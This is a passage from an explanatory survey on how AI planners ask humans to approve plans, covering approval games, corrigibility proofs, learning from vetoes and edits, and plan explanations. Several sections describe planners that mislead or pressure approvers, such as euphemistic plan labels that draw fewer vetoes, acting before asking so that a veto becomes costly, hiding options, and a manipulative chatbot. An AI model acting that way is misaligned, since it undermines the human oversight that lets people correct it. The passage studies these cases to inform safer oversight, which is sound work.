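Then she learns the full version number. For type B code, she does best to refuse 1.0 and agree to 1.1 and 2.0. If she gave the same answers for type A code, she would block a gain of 1 on 1.0 and allow a loss of 2 on 1.1. The planner's best policy is now to ask only about type B and run type A unasked, which secures the gain on 1.0 though it still incurs the loss on 1.1. The pair then gains 4/3 on average, compared with 7/6 if the planner always asked.

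Giving the planner less information can also make it ask less. In another example, the planner offers to fix all the bugs in a programmer's code. For a novice, the fixes are worth 2 if there are few bugs, 3 if there are some and 4 if there are many. For an expert, they are worth −4, −1 and 2, because they can introduce new bugs. A planner that can tell all three levels apart acts without asking only when there are many bugs. One that can't distinguish "some" from "many" acts without asking in both cases, and asks only when there are few. If it asked every time, an expert would refuse every time, even when there are many bugs and the fixes would help her.

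Being able to send short messages can have the same effect. The table below adapts an example from Garber and colleagues in which the planner sees one of three kinds of code and the approver has one of four machines, all equally likely. Their printed payoffs leave two strategies tied, so the table uses 5 instead of 3 for code Z on machine 3.

| Approver's machine | Code X | Code Y | Code Z |
|---|---|---|---|
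| 1 | +15 | −30 | −3 |
| 2 | −30 | +15 | −3 |
| 3 | −30 | −30 | +5 |
| 4 | +30 | +30 | +30 |

With no messages, the planner does best to ask every time. The approver agrees only if she has machine 4, and the pair earns 7.5. If the planner can attach one of two labels to its question, it does best to use them to distinguish X from Y, because confusing those two lowers the payoff most, and to run Z without asking. The pair then averages 9.92. If the planner also asked about Z, Z would have to share a label with X or Y, and the average would be 9.75. With three labels, the planner does best to ask every time again, and the pair averages 10.42. X and Y can be made arbitrarily rare if their payoffs are raised to compensate, so giving the planner two labels instead of none can change it from always asking to almost never asking.

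In all these examples, when one side learns or says more, the average payoff rises or stays the same, as long as both players use the best pair of strategies. The extra information lets them choose better when to carry out the action. This may require the planner to ask more or ask less, so the amount of asking is a poor measure of how well the two work together.

The payoff guarantee fails for an approver who doesn't consider why the planner is asking. In one example, telling such an approver more lowers the average payoff from 1/2 to 1/3. While she can't tell two situations apart, she accepts in both, and the planner submits only code that works in both. Once she can tell them apart, she refuses in the situation where code is bad on average, even though the planner would have screened out the bad code.

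Garber and colleagues' examples refute the assumption that informing people better will by itself make machines defer to them. They don't show how often it makes machines defer less in practice, or that it usually does. In their model, the players interact only once and the machine loses nothing by asking. Finding the best pair of strategies is also computationally hard in general, so real planners and approvers may never find it.

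### The plan as a message

A plan contains some information about what the planner has seen but omits most of it. "Copy the file to the new disk" reads the same whether the disk passed its self-test or reported forty write errors. If the planner could have observed a thousand different situations and its plan can take only a hundred forms, it must use at least one form for several situations, and the approver has to give the same answer in all of them.

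The plan only has to include the facts that could change the approver's answer. In the file deletion game, it has to give the code type but not the script's length or author. But the planner can't always tell which facts matter, because that depends on what the approver knows. The code type matters only because of the approver's operating system, which the planner can't see.

The approver may not know how good the planner's evidence is. Tong notes that the standard assistance game covers uncertainty about what the human wants, but not about facts about the world that the AI knows and the human doesn't. A four-step plan based on a careful inspection of both disks can look identical to one based on a guess.

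Where a few words would give the approver the missing fact, adding them to the plan is better than letting the planner act without asking. In the file deletion game, an enforced approval gate lowers the best payoff from 1.75 to 1.25 if the planner can't describe the code. If the plan includes the word "legacy" or "modern", the payoff with the gate is 2, which is more than the planner could get by acting without asking.

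Sometimes a short message can't tell the approver enough. Attaching the planner's complete log would meet the formal condition for giving the approver the whole decision, but only in a model where reading takes no effort. A person with five minutes to read 10,000 lines won't know what the planner knows, and whether people can understand even a well-made plan is a separate problem. When the planner's information changes by the minute, it can be better for the approver to send information to the planner instead, as staff do when they send limits to the Perseverance rover.

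### When hiding something helps

A planner also influences what its approver sees by choosing which options to list or which log to open. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) asks whether an assistant that fully shares a person's goals would ever show her less than it could. The paper calls an action observation-interfering if another action would have the same effect on the world and the same immediate reward but give her a strictly more informative view.

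An assistant with no private information never needs to do this if both players act optimally. In one example, the assistant installs software on a remote machine, and the user then decides whether to run an experiment. The installation succeeds half the time. The experiment is worth +1 if the installation worked and −2 if it failed. Without a log, the user's best choice is not to run it, which gives a payoff of zero. A helpful assistant turns logging on so that she can see when the installation has failed. She then runs the experiment only after a success, and the average payoff rises to 0.5.

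Private information can give an assistant a reason to remove options. Suppose the user asks for a list of ten versions of a software package, and only the assistant knows which versions will work with her other programs. If it can't send her a message, its best move is to remove the incompatible versions from the list, so that any version she picks will work.

With seven versions missing, the user learns less from the shortened list if she knows nothing about how the assistant chooses what to remove, but if she knows that it removes exactly the incompatible versions, she learns more of what she needs than she would from the full list. Emmons and colleagues prove that some optimal pair of strategies always avoids interference in this wider sense, which considers the assistant's whole strategy. An assistant with an unlimited channel to the user also doesn't need to hide individual items, because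 it can leave the list alone and tell her which versions work.

For plan approval, this suggests that a plan should state how the planner narrowed down the options. A note such as "Three versions shown; seven left out because they conflict with your other software" spares the approver from reviewing unusable options and gives them a reason they can challenge. MAPGEN's finished plans had no such note about the observations they left out. Without one, an approver can't tell whether the planner left out unusable options or ones that compete with the option it prefers.

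An assistant can also interfere with what a user sees in order to learn her preferences. Suppose she is choosing between two computers built for ordinary processing. The assistant will later have to choose for her between an ordinary machine and one built around graphics chips, and it doesn't know which she prefers. If it makes one of today's machines look like a graphics machine, it can learn her preference from her choice. This serves her only if the later benefit outweighs the false label's effect on today's choice. It is unnecessary if she can tell the assistant what she prefers, and an approval screen already provides a place to ask.

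The remaining reason is human error. Suppose a user must choose between two settings for a command. The better setting is worth 1 or 7, with equal probability, and the worse one is worth nothing. A long manual shows which setting is better and by how much, while a short summary shows only which is better. Emmons and colleagues assume that people err more often when the options are close in value, following the same smooth curve used earlier for imperfect approvers. With the noise $\beta$ set to 1, a user who reads the manual picks the wrong setting 27% of the time when the difference is 1 and almost never when it is 7, so she gets 3.86 on average. A user who reads the summary treats the better setting as worth 4, the average of 1 and 7. She errs 2% of the time and gets 3.93 on average.

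The advantage is small, and it comes from an assumed pattern of error rather than a test with readers. The summary helps only because it omits a fact that couldn't change the right answer. A summary of the archive plan that left out the order of the last two steps would also be shorter, but the approver couldn't tell from it whether the deletion came before the check.

Emmons and colleagues use "interference" instead of "deception" because a person who knows the assistant's strategy can still form accurate beliefs, though less certain ones. In simulations where each side saw different features of some products, hiding products conveyed the assistant's private information but destroyed information that only the person had. The more private information the assistant had, the stronger its incentive to hide products. These results assume that the assistant and the person share a payoff. A planner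 that pursues approval for its own sake has different reasons to hide things, and an approver may be unable to tell from the screen which kind of planner they are dealing with.

### Ranking deference above the task

A planner may calculate that it shouldn't ask for approval, so a designer might make asking a requirement that those calculations can't override. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, proposes this for agents that people must be able to correct and shut down. The agent has five objectives, in order of priority: waiting for the human, keeping the off switch usable, telling the truth, avoiding lasting side effects, and doing the task. It maximises a weighted sum of these objectives, with weights far enough apart that success at the task can't make up for a breach of the other four.

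If the task payoff lies between −5 and 5 and the score for side effects is either 0 or −1, weights of 23, 13, 12, 11 and 1 satisfy Nayebi's conditions. Waiting scores +1 on the top objective and acting unasked scores −1, so after weighting they differ by 46. The lower objectives together can offset at most 45 of that difference. The agent therefore waits in the file deletion game whatever code it has. Nayebi proves that it does so however information is divided between the players, so the surprising results that Garber and colleagues found no longer occur.

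Shutting itself off also scores −1, so this agent must submit even a script it would otherwise discard. If it could not tell the approver anything about the code, the pair would earn only 1. But Nayebi lets the agent send messages, and it chooses the one that most helps the task from among the truthful messages with the fewest side effects. If one of those messages names the code type, the pair earns 2 and the approver makes every decision.

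The proof that the agent waits is short because the designer rewards waiting directly. Unlike the robot in the original game, Nayebi's agent defers even if its beliefs about the task are wrong. This requires the designer to succeed in giving it these objectives.

Nayebi allows for imperfect training. For a single decision, the probability that the agent acts unasked, lies or causes avoidable side effects is at most $C\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ combines errors in the learned objectives with errors in planning, and $C$ shrinks as the gaps between the weights widen. With the weights above, $C$ is about 2.3, so guaranteeing a probability below 7% requires an $\varepsilon$ of no more than 0.03 on a score that spans about 100 points. Wider gaps help only if the errors don't grow with the weights.

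The guarantee weakens quickly as the number of decisions grows. The proof requires either a cap on rewards or a discount factor $\gamma$ (the weight on the next round's reward relative to this one's) that is below a third even in the most favourable case. An agent with such a factor gives almost no weight to what happens five steps later, a serious handicap for a planner. The bound on failure also contains the sum $1 + \gamma^{-1} + \dots + \gamma^{-(T-1)}$ for $T$ rounds. With $\gamma = 0.3$ and 30 rounds, this multiplies the effect of any error by about $2 \times 10^{15}$. The theorem therefore offers no useful assurance for a thirty-step plan unless the errors are practically zero, although failures may be far rarer than the upper bound allows.

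Someone also has to measure truthfulness and side effects. Nayebi suggests existing tests for both and says they work for conversations of about 4,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models process), but expects agents that work for hours to need richer data. Even a truthful message can leave out a fact the approver needs. For example, "The script deletes the files you listed" would be true of a script that deletes legacy code on the right system, but it wouldn't help an approver who needs to know which system that is.

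For the arrangement to benefit people, Nayebi adds two assumptions. Doing nothing must be acceptable on average, and the approver must be vigilant, meaning that she stops the action whenever what she has seen and heard implies that it would be worse than doing nothing. Nayebi gives a counterexample in which neither assumption holds. The action is worth −2, doing nothing is worth −1, and the approver says yes to everything. The agent waits, tells the truth, receives permission and takes the harmful action.

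## What can a planner learn from vetoes and edits?

An approver who accepts every plan gives the planner no information about what she wants. Vetoes and edits do, but only some planners can use that information. Suppose the archive's owner vetoes a plan that ends by deleting the originals. A classical planner can rule out that sequence and search for another that reaches its goal. The goal still requires clearing the old disk, so the next plan may copy the folder uncompressed and then delete the originals. The owner could veto one plan after another, and the planner's goal would still not include keeping the originals.

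### A payoff that only the human knows

In an assistance game, finding out what the owner wants is part of the planner's task. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, defined it as a game between a human and a robot who act in the same world and see each other's actions. At each step both receive the same payoff, $R(s, a^H, a^R; \theta)$, where $s$ is the state of the world, $a^H$ and $a^R$ are their actions, and $\theta$ stands for the human's preferences. Only the human knows $\theta$. The robot starts with a probability for each possible value and revises these probabilities as it watches the human:

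$$P(\theta \mid a^H) \propto P(\theta)\,P(a^H \mid \theta)$$

The last factor is the chance that someone with preferences $\theta$ would act as the human did, and a veto counts as such an action. If people who want their originals kept would nearly always veto the archive plan, and people who want them deleted seldom would, a veto makes it more probable that the human wants them kept. The planner may then leave the deletion out of its next proposal, even though the human first asked for a clear disk.

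Because the payoff is shared, the human has a reason to teach. In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a paperclip is worth $\theta$ to her and a staple is worth $1-\theta$. She makes two items, and the robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose $\theta$ is 0.52, and the robot initially considers every value from 0 to 1 equally likely and expects people to maximise the value of their own output. If she does that, she makes two paperclips, worth 1.04, and the robot concludes that she prefers paperclips and makes 90, worth 46.8. If she instead makes one of each, worth 1, the robot concludes that she values both equally and makes 50 of each, worth 50. She gives up 0.04 in the first round and gains 3.2 in the second. An approver does something similar when she spends a minute on an edit that matters little today but will improve later plans.

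### How much an answer reveals

In information theory, a yes-or-no answer carries one bit of information when yes and no are equally likely. Suppose the owner may want the archive compressed or uncompressed, and the originals deleted or kept. That makes four possible preferences, each favouring a different plan. If all four are equally likely, identifying the right one takes $\log_2 4 = 2$ bits.

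The planner proposes one plan, and the owner accepts it only if it is her favourite. She says yes with probability 1/4 and no with probability 3/4, so her answer yields on average

$$-\tfrac{1}{4}\log_2\tfrac{1}{4} - \tfrac{3}{4}\log_2\tfrac{3}{4} \approx 0.50 + 0.31 = 0.81 \text{ bits}$$

Suppose a planner proposes one of four plans, each equally likely to be the user's favourite. If she approves only her favourite, a yes identifies it and yields 2 bits of information, but a veto leaves three possibilities and yields only 0.42 bits. If she can instead edit the proposal into her favourite plan, the planner learns all 2 bits whichever plan she prefers. The gap grows with the number of possibilities. With 1,000 equally likely favourites, a yes or no to one plan yields about 0.01 bits on average, while an edit into the preferred plan yields almost 10.

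A planner limited to yes-or-no answers can do better by asking about one feature at a time. "May I delete the originals?" divides the four possible preferences evenly and yields 1 bit, so two such questions are enough to identify the owner's. Edits can yield less than the full 2 bits. If the owner strikes out the deletion without looking at the compression step, the planner learns only her preference about deletion and should not conclude that she wants the archive compressed.

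Bits also ignore what is at stake. A mistake about compression wastes some disk space, while a mistake about deletion could destroy the records.

### Learning from slightly better plans

A busy approver fixes what she notices and may never produce her favourite plan. Shivaswamy and Joachims (2012), in *Online Structured Prediction via Coactive Learning*, studied how a system can learn from such partial improvements. In each round $t$ the system receives a task $x_t$ and presents a result $y_t$, such as a list of search results or, here, a plan. The user returns a somewhat better version, $\bar{y}_t$. Its value to her is a weighted sum of its features, $U(x, y) = w_* \cdot \phi(x, y)$, and the system doesn't know the weights $w_*$. It keeps its own estimate $w_t$, presents whatever scores highest under that estimate, and after each edit adds the change in features:

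$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \phi(x_t, \bar{y}_t) - \phi(x_t, y_t)$$

Suppose the features of an archive plan are its number of checks and its number of deletions. The plan has one of each. The owner adds a second check and removes the deletion, which changes the features from (1, 1) to (2, 0), so the system raises its weight on checks by 1 and lowers its weight on deletions by 1. The same rule can handle a veto if we treat it as an edit that leaves an empty plan, with features (0, 0). Vetoing the original plan would then lower both weights by 1, even though the owner had no complaint about the checks.

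The method's guarantee depends on how good the edits are. Shivaswamy and Joachims assume that

$$U(x_t, \bar{y}_t) - U(x_t, y_t) \ge \alpha\,[U(x_t, y_t^*) - U(x_t, y_t)] - \xi_t$$

where $y_t^*$ is the best possible result. The number $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, is the share of the possible improvement that an edit achieves. The allowance $\xi_t$ covers edits that achieve less, including those that make the plan worse. Regret is the average gap in value between the best results and those the system presented. After $T$ rounds it is at most

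$$\frac{1}{\alpha T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\xi_t + \frac{2R\lVert w_*\rVert}{\alpha\sqrt{T}}$$

where $R$ is the largest possible length of a feature vector. The proof compares two quantities. Each edit increases the overlap between the learned and true weights by exactly the value it adds. But the learned weights can't grow longer than $2R\sqrt{T}$, because the system always presents what it currently ranks highest. The total value that edits add therefore grows no faster than $\sqrt{T}$, which means that the system soon leaves less to improve.

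Quadrupling the number of edits halves the second term, and no algorithm can beat that rate in general. The first term may not shrink at all. If edits fall short by 0.1 on average and $\alpha$ is 0.5, it stays at 0.2 however long the system learns. Learning can be slow even with no shortfall. If $R$ and $\lVert w_*\rVert$ are both 1 and $\alpha$ is still 0.5, regret after 100 edits is guaranteed to be at most 0.4, where the worst possible is 2. Someone who edits one plan a week would take about two years to make 100 edits, although a real system may learn faster than the guarantee.

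Shivaswamy and Joachims tested whether ordinary behaviour provides usable edits, using data from 16 students who had answered questions with Google. They moved the results each student clicked to the top of the list, then scored the original and new lists using assessors' judgments of relevance. The new list was better in about 60% of cases and worse in about 10%. Plans are harder to edit well than lists of links, because a change to one step can break another.

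### Planners that learned from their users' changes

MAPGEN kept its users' edits in the day's plan as far as it could, but a planner can also use edits to improve later plans. Canoy, Bucarey and colleagues (2021) observed in *Learn-n-Route* that people who plan delivery routes usually modify what their software proposes, or go back to an old plan that worked. These people may know where drivers like to stop for lunch or which customers prefer an early delivery, but find it hard to express this as rules.

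Canoy and colleagues therefore used past routes to estimate the probability $p$ that a driver goes from one stop to another, and gave each leg a weight of $-\log p$. If drivers leaving a bakery went next to a school on eight days out of ten and to a hospital on the other two, the weights are 0.22 and 1.61. Ordinary routing software can then minimise the total weight, either alone or combined with distance. On data from a small transport company, this produced routes closer to the ones people had used than minimising distance alone did, so planners would have had less to change.

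The method learns from finished routes without comparing them with the software's drafts, so it can't distinguish a leg that someone insisted on from one that nobody bothered to change. Past plans also reflect what was possible at the time. A driver may have always visited the hospital last only because its loading bay opened at noon. *Learning Probabilistic Hierarchical Task Networks to Capture User Preferences* (2010) addresses this problem by taking into account which other plans were feasible.

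In *DoubleAgents* (Long, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), an agent that organises university seminars turns users' edits and answers into written rules. It proposes a plan, such as emailing four speakers to ask when they are free, and the user approves the plan and then the individual emails. In one example, a professor asks to speak over Zoom. No rule covers this, so the agent asks the organiser, who types "Zoom is allowed." The agent records this as a rule and will apply it if a student speaker makes the same request. But the organiser may have meant it only as an exception for a professor he was keen to invite. He can read the rule and correct it, which would be harder if the agent stored his preferences as numerical weights.

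Ten people tried the system over two days of simulated organising. They became more comfortable handing over tasks, though this doesn't show that the rules were right. They still wanted control over unusual cases and actions that depended on context.

Even an edit the planner must reject can be useful. *RADAR-X* (2020) describes a planner whose users can ask why it didn't follow an alternative they had in mind. If the alternative won't work, the planner explains why, then looks for a valid plan that keeps as much of the suggestion as possible.

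### Building a house without seeing the blueprint

These systems learn preferences without solving an assistance game. Solving one is much harder because the assistant must plan for every preference the person might have. For years researchers solved only games with a handful of possible goals. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) trained an assistant for a game with more than $10^{400}$ possible goals. The assistant helps a person build a house in a version of Minecraft, a video game in which players place and break blocks, but only the person can see the blueprint. Both gain a point for each correct placement or removal and lose a point for each incorrect one.

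Laidlaw and colleagues first tried PPO, a standard method of learning by trial and error. Early guesses about the house are mostly wrong and lose points, so PPO learned to build almost nothing. In AssistanceZero, a neural network estimates which block belongs at each location and what the person will do next, and a separate search program uses these estimates to compare possible sequences of moves. With the same simulated partner, AssistanceZero built 27% of the house, compared with 7% for the best version of PPO.

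They also compared it with two assistants modelled on common ways of training AI. The first learned to predict a builder's next move, much as autocomplete predicts a programmer's next line. The second started from the first and then learned to imitate an expert human assistant. These are the results with a more realistic simulated builder:

| Assistant | House completed | Builder's place and break actions | Share built by the assistant |
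|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 245 | – |
| Predicts the builder | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
| Imitates an expert assistant | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

Sixteen people then each built a house alone, and again with the imitating assistant, with AssistanceZero and with a human expert. On a five-point scale of helpfulness, they gave the imitating assistant an average of 1.7, AssistanceZero 3.1 and the human expert 4.0. They also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. Several were impressed by how AssistanceZero learned from corrections. In one case it had built the walls too high, and when the person broke one of the extra blocks, it broke the rest.

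AssistanceZero could guess safely because a wrong block is easy to remove. An assistant that deleted archives on a guess and waited for corrections would be dangerous. The players also had a blueprint, so they knew exactly what they wanted.

Such methods can scale only so far. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies a game that a human and an assistant play over many rounds. Its algorithms guarantee that, in the long run, the two players earn at least about 63% of what the best fixed pair of strategies would have earned. No efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share in every such game unless RP = NP, which most complexity theorists doubt. The guarantee also requires the human to follow one of the algorithms, which few approvers would do.

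### One edit, several meanings

When the archive's owner strikes out "Delete the originals", the edit doesn't show why, and each possible reason calls for a different plan next time. Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026), in *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*, describe the same problem with robots, where one correction to a movement changes many features at once. They keep the robot's motion fixed and let the person move objects in the scene, so only the moved object can explain the change. A planner could do something similar by keeping the plan fixed and asking about different circumstances, such as "Would you allow the deletion if there were a second copy?"

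A planner can also learn from the timing of a correction. *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (2026) treats the moment when a person interrupts a robot as evidence about the preceding behaviour, in addition to the evidence in the correction itself. Plan approval does not provide this evidence, because the approver corrects the plan before execution begins.

Some edits reflect a preference the approver has just formed. *How Constraints and Preferences Shape Travel Planning* (2026) interviewed travellers and travel agents and found that people refine their preferences and constraints while they plan, whereas AI tools often treat them as fixed. The original assistance game also keeps $\theta$ fixed. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues let it change from round to round, but only in a sequence settled before the game begins. That assumption fails when the agent's first hotel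 proposal makes a traveller realise she wants a quieter one.

An approver may also have no preference to reveal. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) considers people who must choose between options they can't compare. Such a person may pick one option today and the other tomorrow, and a system designed on the assumption that she always has a preference will classify her as an unreliable judge. In the off-switch game, a planner has less incentive to wait for an unreliable judge's decision. A screen that offers only "accept" and "veto" could therefore make the planner less deferential, because it forces people to choose even when they have no preference. A third button for "I can't decide" would avoid this, provided the planner doesn't count it as approval.

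### A planner with the wrong model of its approver

All this learning depends on the planner's assumptions about which preferences are possible and how people with each preference behave. Carey points out that wrong starting probabilities can remove a robot's reason to obey, as a sign error can, and that further evidence may not correct them.

Suppose a planner starts with a 0.1% probability that the owner wants her originals kept. In its model, she strikes out the deletion 99% of the time if she wants them kept, and 1% of the time, by mistake, if she doesn't. After she strikes it out once, the probability that she wants them kept rises to about 9%, so a mistake is still the more likely explanation. After a second, independent edit, it rises to 91%. But if the planner starts at zero, the probability stays at zero however often she objects, because Bayes' rule multiplies the starting probability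 by a factor for each new piece of evidence.

Carey concludes that a system would be safe from such errors only if it were uncertain about everything that could matter, which is unrealistic. Learning can still be useful for everyday preferences, where a mistake leads only to another edit.

A planner can also have the right list of preferences and misread the approver's actions. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, give an example with building blocks. A human and a robot have stacked two blocks and will each add one more, the human first. Shape A needs both new blocks at the side, and shape B needs one at the side and one on top. The robot assumes that the human acts as if she were working alone. Someone who wants A would then put her block at the side, while someone who wants B is equally likely to choose either place. If the robot's probability for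 A starts at $b$, a block at the side raises it to

$$\frac{2b}{1+b}$$

If $b$ is 0.2, the result is only 1/3. The robot still expects B and puts its block on top, which completes B. If the human puts her block on top instead, the robot puts its own at the side and again completes B. Whenever $b$ is below 1/3, a person who wants A can't get it, whatever she does.

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac solve this with a robot that assumes the human chose her action knowing how it would be read. Someone who wanted B would put her block on top, because that leaves no doubt, so the robot infers A from a block at the side. This robot builds the right shape every time if the human does choose this way, but it can do worse than the first robot if she doesn't. With $b$ at 0.2, the first robot builds the right shape 80% of the time, because it always builds B. The second robot, paired with a person who wants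 B and picks a place at random, builds A by mistake half the time, so its success rate is $0.2 + 0.8 \times 0.5 = 60\%$.

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac argue that such a robot still gives people more control over the outcome, since their actions affect it more. That is true here, because a person who wants A can now get it. But she has to know the code, and neither player in this game can speak. If an approval screen has room for a comment, the owner can write "keep the originals until March", which is much harder to misread than a deleted line.

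### Obeying an instruction and leaving room for a good one

A planner can obey every veto and still control the decision by influencing which plans its approver vetoes. *Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) separates obedience from this kind of influence with three definitions for an agent that a human may ask to shut down. Let $H=0$ mean that the human asks, $S=0$ mean that the agent shuts down, and $U$ be the value of the outcome to the human.

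- **Obedience:** the agent always shuts down when she asks, $P(S=0 \mid \mathrm{do}(H=0)) = 1$. The "do" means that this must hold even for requests that she would not normally make.
- **Vigilance:** as in Nayebi's proposal, she asks for shutdown whenever her information implies that continuing would be worse on average than stopping.
- **Caution:** stopping the agent does no harm on average, $\mathbb{E}[U_{S=0}] \ge 0$, where zero is a neutral outcome.

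An agent is "shutdown instructable" if it is obedient and cautious and ensures that the human is vigilant. Carey and Everitt prove that such an agent does the human no harm on average. Caution ensures that always stopping the agent would be acceptable. A vigilant human stops it whenever continuing would be worse, and it obeys, so the result is at least as good as always stopping it.

An enforced approval gate can ensure that the planner obeys vetoes, but not that the approver stays vigilant. A planner that describes the deletion as "tidy the old disk" may respect every veto and still receive fewer of them. Caution rules out a different tactic, where the planner moves the accounts department's files before asking for approval. That could make a veto so disruptive that even a vigilant approver would let the plan continue.

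Instead of following instructions, an agent can act on what it knows the human wants. Carey and Everitt call an agent "shutdown aligned" if it shuts down whenever it should, regardless of what the human asks. In their example, a chatbot that manipulates its user and then does the opposite of what she requests can still meet this standard if it works out what she really wants. A planner that had learned its owner's preferences perfectly could likewise produce good plans while giving her no say in them, and she would have no protection if the learning went wrong.

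Vigilance is limited by the information the approver has. Suppose nine out of ten plans labelled "tidy the old disk" are worth 1 to the owner and the tenth is worth −5. The average is 0.4, so an owner who sees only the label can accept all ten and still count as vigilant. To reject only the tenth, she needs a description that distinguishes it from the others and that she understands.

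## Can people understand a plan well enough to judge it?

An approver may be unable to follow a plan even when it is described accurately. Plans can be hard to understand for several reasons, and a remedy for one may not help with another.

Long plans are hard to judge because their steps depend on one another. The archive plan has four steps, which form six pairs. A plan with 30 steps has 435 pairs, and any of them may contain a fault, such as a deletion that comes before the check it should wait for. Conditions also make a plan harder to judge, since a plan with ten independent yes-or-no conditions can unfold in up to $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ ways. An approver can read the ten conditions in a minute, but she probably won't notice that the plan is dangerous only when the third and the eighth both fail.

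A single line can be just as hard to judge if it doesn't state its effects. The command "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it means approving whatever the script contains. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (first posted in April 2026), Zhong, Liao and colleagues analysed 290 public reports of AI agents that had damaged or leaked files, or had flaws that could lead to this. Uninformative approval prompts played a part in 31 of them (11%). Problems with user review played a part in 105 altogether, including 80 in which the user had let the agent act without asking. Since people mostly report what goes wrong, these figures don't show how often an uninformative prompt leads to harm.

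Even a short, explicit plan can look wrong to someone who lacks a fact that the planner has. Research on explaining plans has focused on this problem.

### Correcting the approver's picture

MAPGEN's explanations could list hundreds of constraints, whether or not the user already knew them. In *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017) proposed a method, model reconciliation, that starts from what the user believes about the task and corrects those beliefs until the plan makes sense in light of them.

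The method compares two models of the task. Each contains the facts at the start, the goal, and the preconditions, effects and cost of every action. Let $M^P$ be the planner's model and $M^A$ the approver's. Let $C(\pi, M)$ be the cost of plan $\pi$ according to model $M$, which is infinite if the plan doesn't work, and let $C^*(M)$ be the cost of the best plan in that model. The planner proposes a plan $\pi$ that is the best in its own model. The plan needs explaining if the approver's model contains a better one:

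$$C(\pi, M^A) > C^*(M^A)$$

An explanation is a set $E$ of corrections, each of which brings one of the approver's beliefs into line with the planner's model. It is complete if the plan is the best one in the corrected model, which we can write as $M^A + E$:

$$C(\pi, M^A + E) = C^*(M^A + E)$$

The software looks for the smallest set of corrections that makes the proposed plan the best one. It tries single corrections, then pairs, then groups of three, and runs a planner each time to check the result.

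Suppose the archive is a 400-gigabyte folder that compresses to 250 gigabytes. The new disk is nearly full, with 300 gigabytes free, but the owner believes it is almost empty, so she wonders why the plan spends an hour on compression.

| Plan | Time according to the owner's model | Time according to the planner's model |
|---|---|---|
| Compress, copy, check, delete | 96 minutes | 96 minutes |
| Copy, check, delete | 57 minutes | Impossible |

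It is enough to tell her that the new disk has only 300 gigabytes free. The shorter plan then becomes impossible in her model too, and she can see why the longer plan includes compression. Telling her that the longer plan works would not have helped, because she never doubted that.

To test the method, Chakraborti and colleagues simulated a person's model by deleting random parts of the planner's. In a standard block-stacking problem with ten differences between the two models, the explanation needed only two or three corrections. In a logistics problem with five differences, it needed four or all five. The search also slowed as the number of differences grew. For the block problems, it took between 2 and 19 seconds with three differences, and between 48 seconds and almost two hours with ten.

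The smallest explanation that justifies a plan may stop justifying it once the person learns more. Chakraborti and colleagues give the example of a Fetch, a one-armed robot that must tuck in its arm and crouch before it moves, or it may topple over. Tucking the arm also makes it crouch. Someone who thinks the robot can simply drive off will accept the tucking once she learns that moving requires a tucked arm. If she later learns that moving also requires crouching, the plan will look wrong again, because she doesn't know that tucking makes the robot crouch. A more durable explanation would include both the crouching requirement and this effect of tucking from the start, so that no further correction could make the plan look wrong.

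### What a complete explanation can leave out

A "complete" explanation here only has to make the plan look like the best way to reach the stated goal. Suppose the owner also believes that the nightly backup holds a copy of the archive, but the planner has a log showing that the backup stopped months ago. The missing backup doesn't change how long either plan takes, and the goal doesn't mention backups, so the smallest complete explanation omits it. But she may be willing to delete the originals because she thinks a copy exists. Sending her every difference between the two models would include this fact, but she might miss it in a long list. For approval, an explanation should also cover facts that bear on the damage a plan could do.

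The method treats the planner's model as correct. In the faulty description of the archive task, for example, deletion requires only that the originals exist, so the planner may propose to compress, copy, delete and check, in that order. The owner's model rightly requires a successful check before deletion, which makes the plan impossible in her model. The software would treat this as her mistake and offer the correction "Deleting the originals does not require a successful check." If she accepted this, she would be worse off than before. But the false assumption now has its own sentence, where she is more likely to notice it than in the order of two steps.

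She then needs a way to correct the planner. *Bi-Directional Mental Model Reconciliation for Human-Robot Interaction with Large Language Models* (2025) proposes a dialogue in which either side can correct the other, because neither is likely to start with a complete model. For instance, if the owner and the planner disagree about the backup, they can settle it by checking the log together.

The software also needs a model of what the approver believes, and few people would write out everything they believe about a task. *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2026) describes explanations designed to work for any of several sets of beliefs the approver might hold. *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (2026) instead uses a language model to infer from a user's question where her beliefs differ from the robot's model. If the inference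 were wrong, the explanation would cover something she already knew.

If the owner can ask "why not?", the agent doesn't have to guess what she needs explained. *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (2021) turns the user's question into an extra constraint, and the planner plans again under it. If she asks why the agent can't skip compression, the planner searches for a plan without it and reports that none exists. This works only for doubts that occur to her, and she wouldn't ask about a backup she believed was running.

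### Do such explanations help?

In *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2018) studied plan explanations with people in a mock search-and-rescue mission. A robot works inside a damaged building while a commander outside has a map from before the disaster. In the first study, 22 people took the robot's part and marked corrections on the commander's map to justify 12 routes. Most marked every difference between the maps when they could mark as much as they liked, and most gave the smallest complete explanation when told to use as little information as possible. Participants generally thought such corrections were necessary but were less sure the corrections were sufficient, and some added notes comparing the route with alternatives.

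In the second study, 27 other people played the commander. They had to say whether each route was the best possible or merely workable, and could give up a few points for an explanation. Those who asked for one usually answered correctly, and most participants found the explanations helpful and easy to understand.

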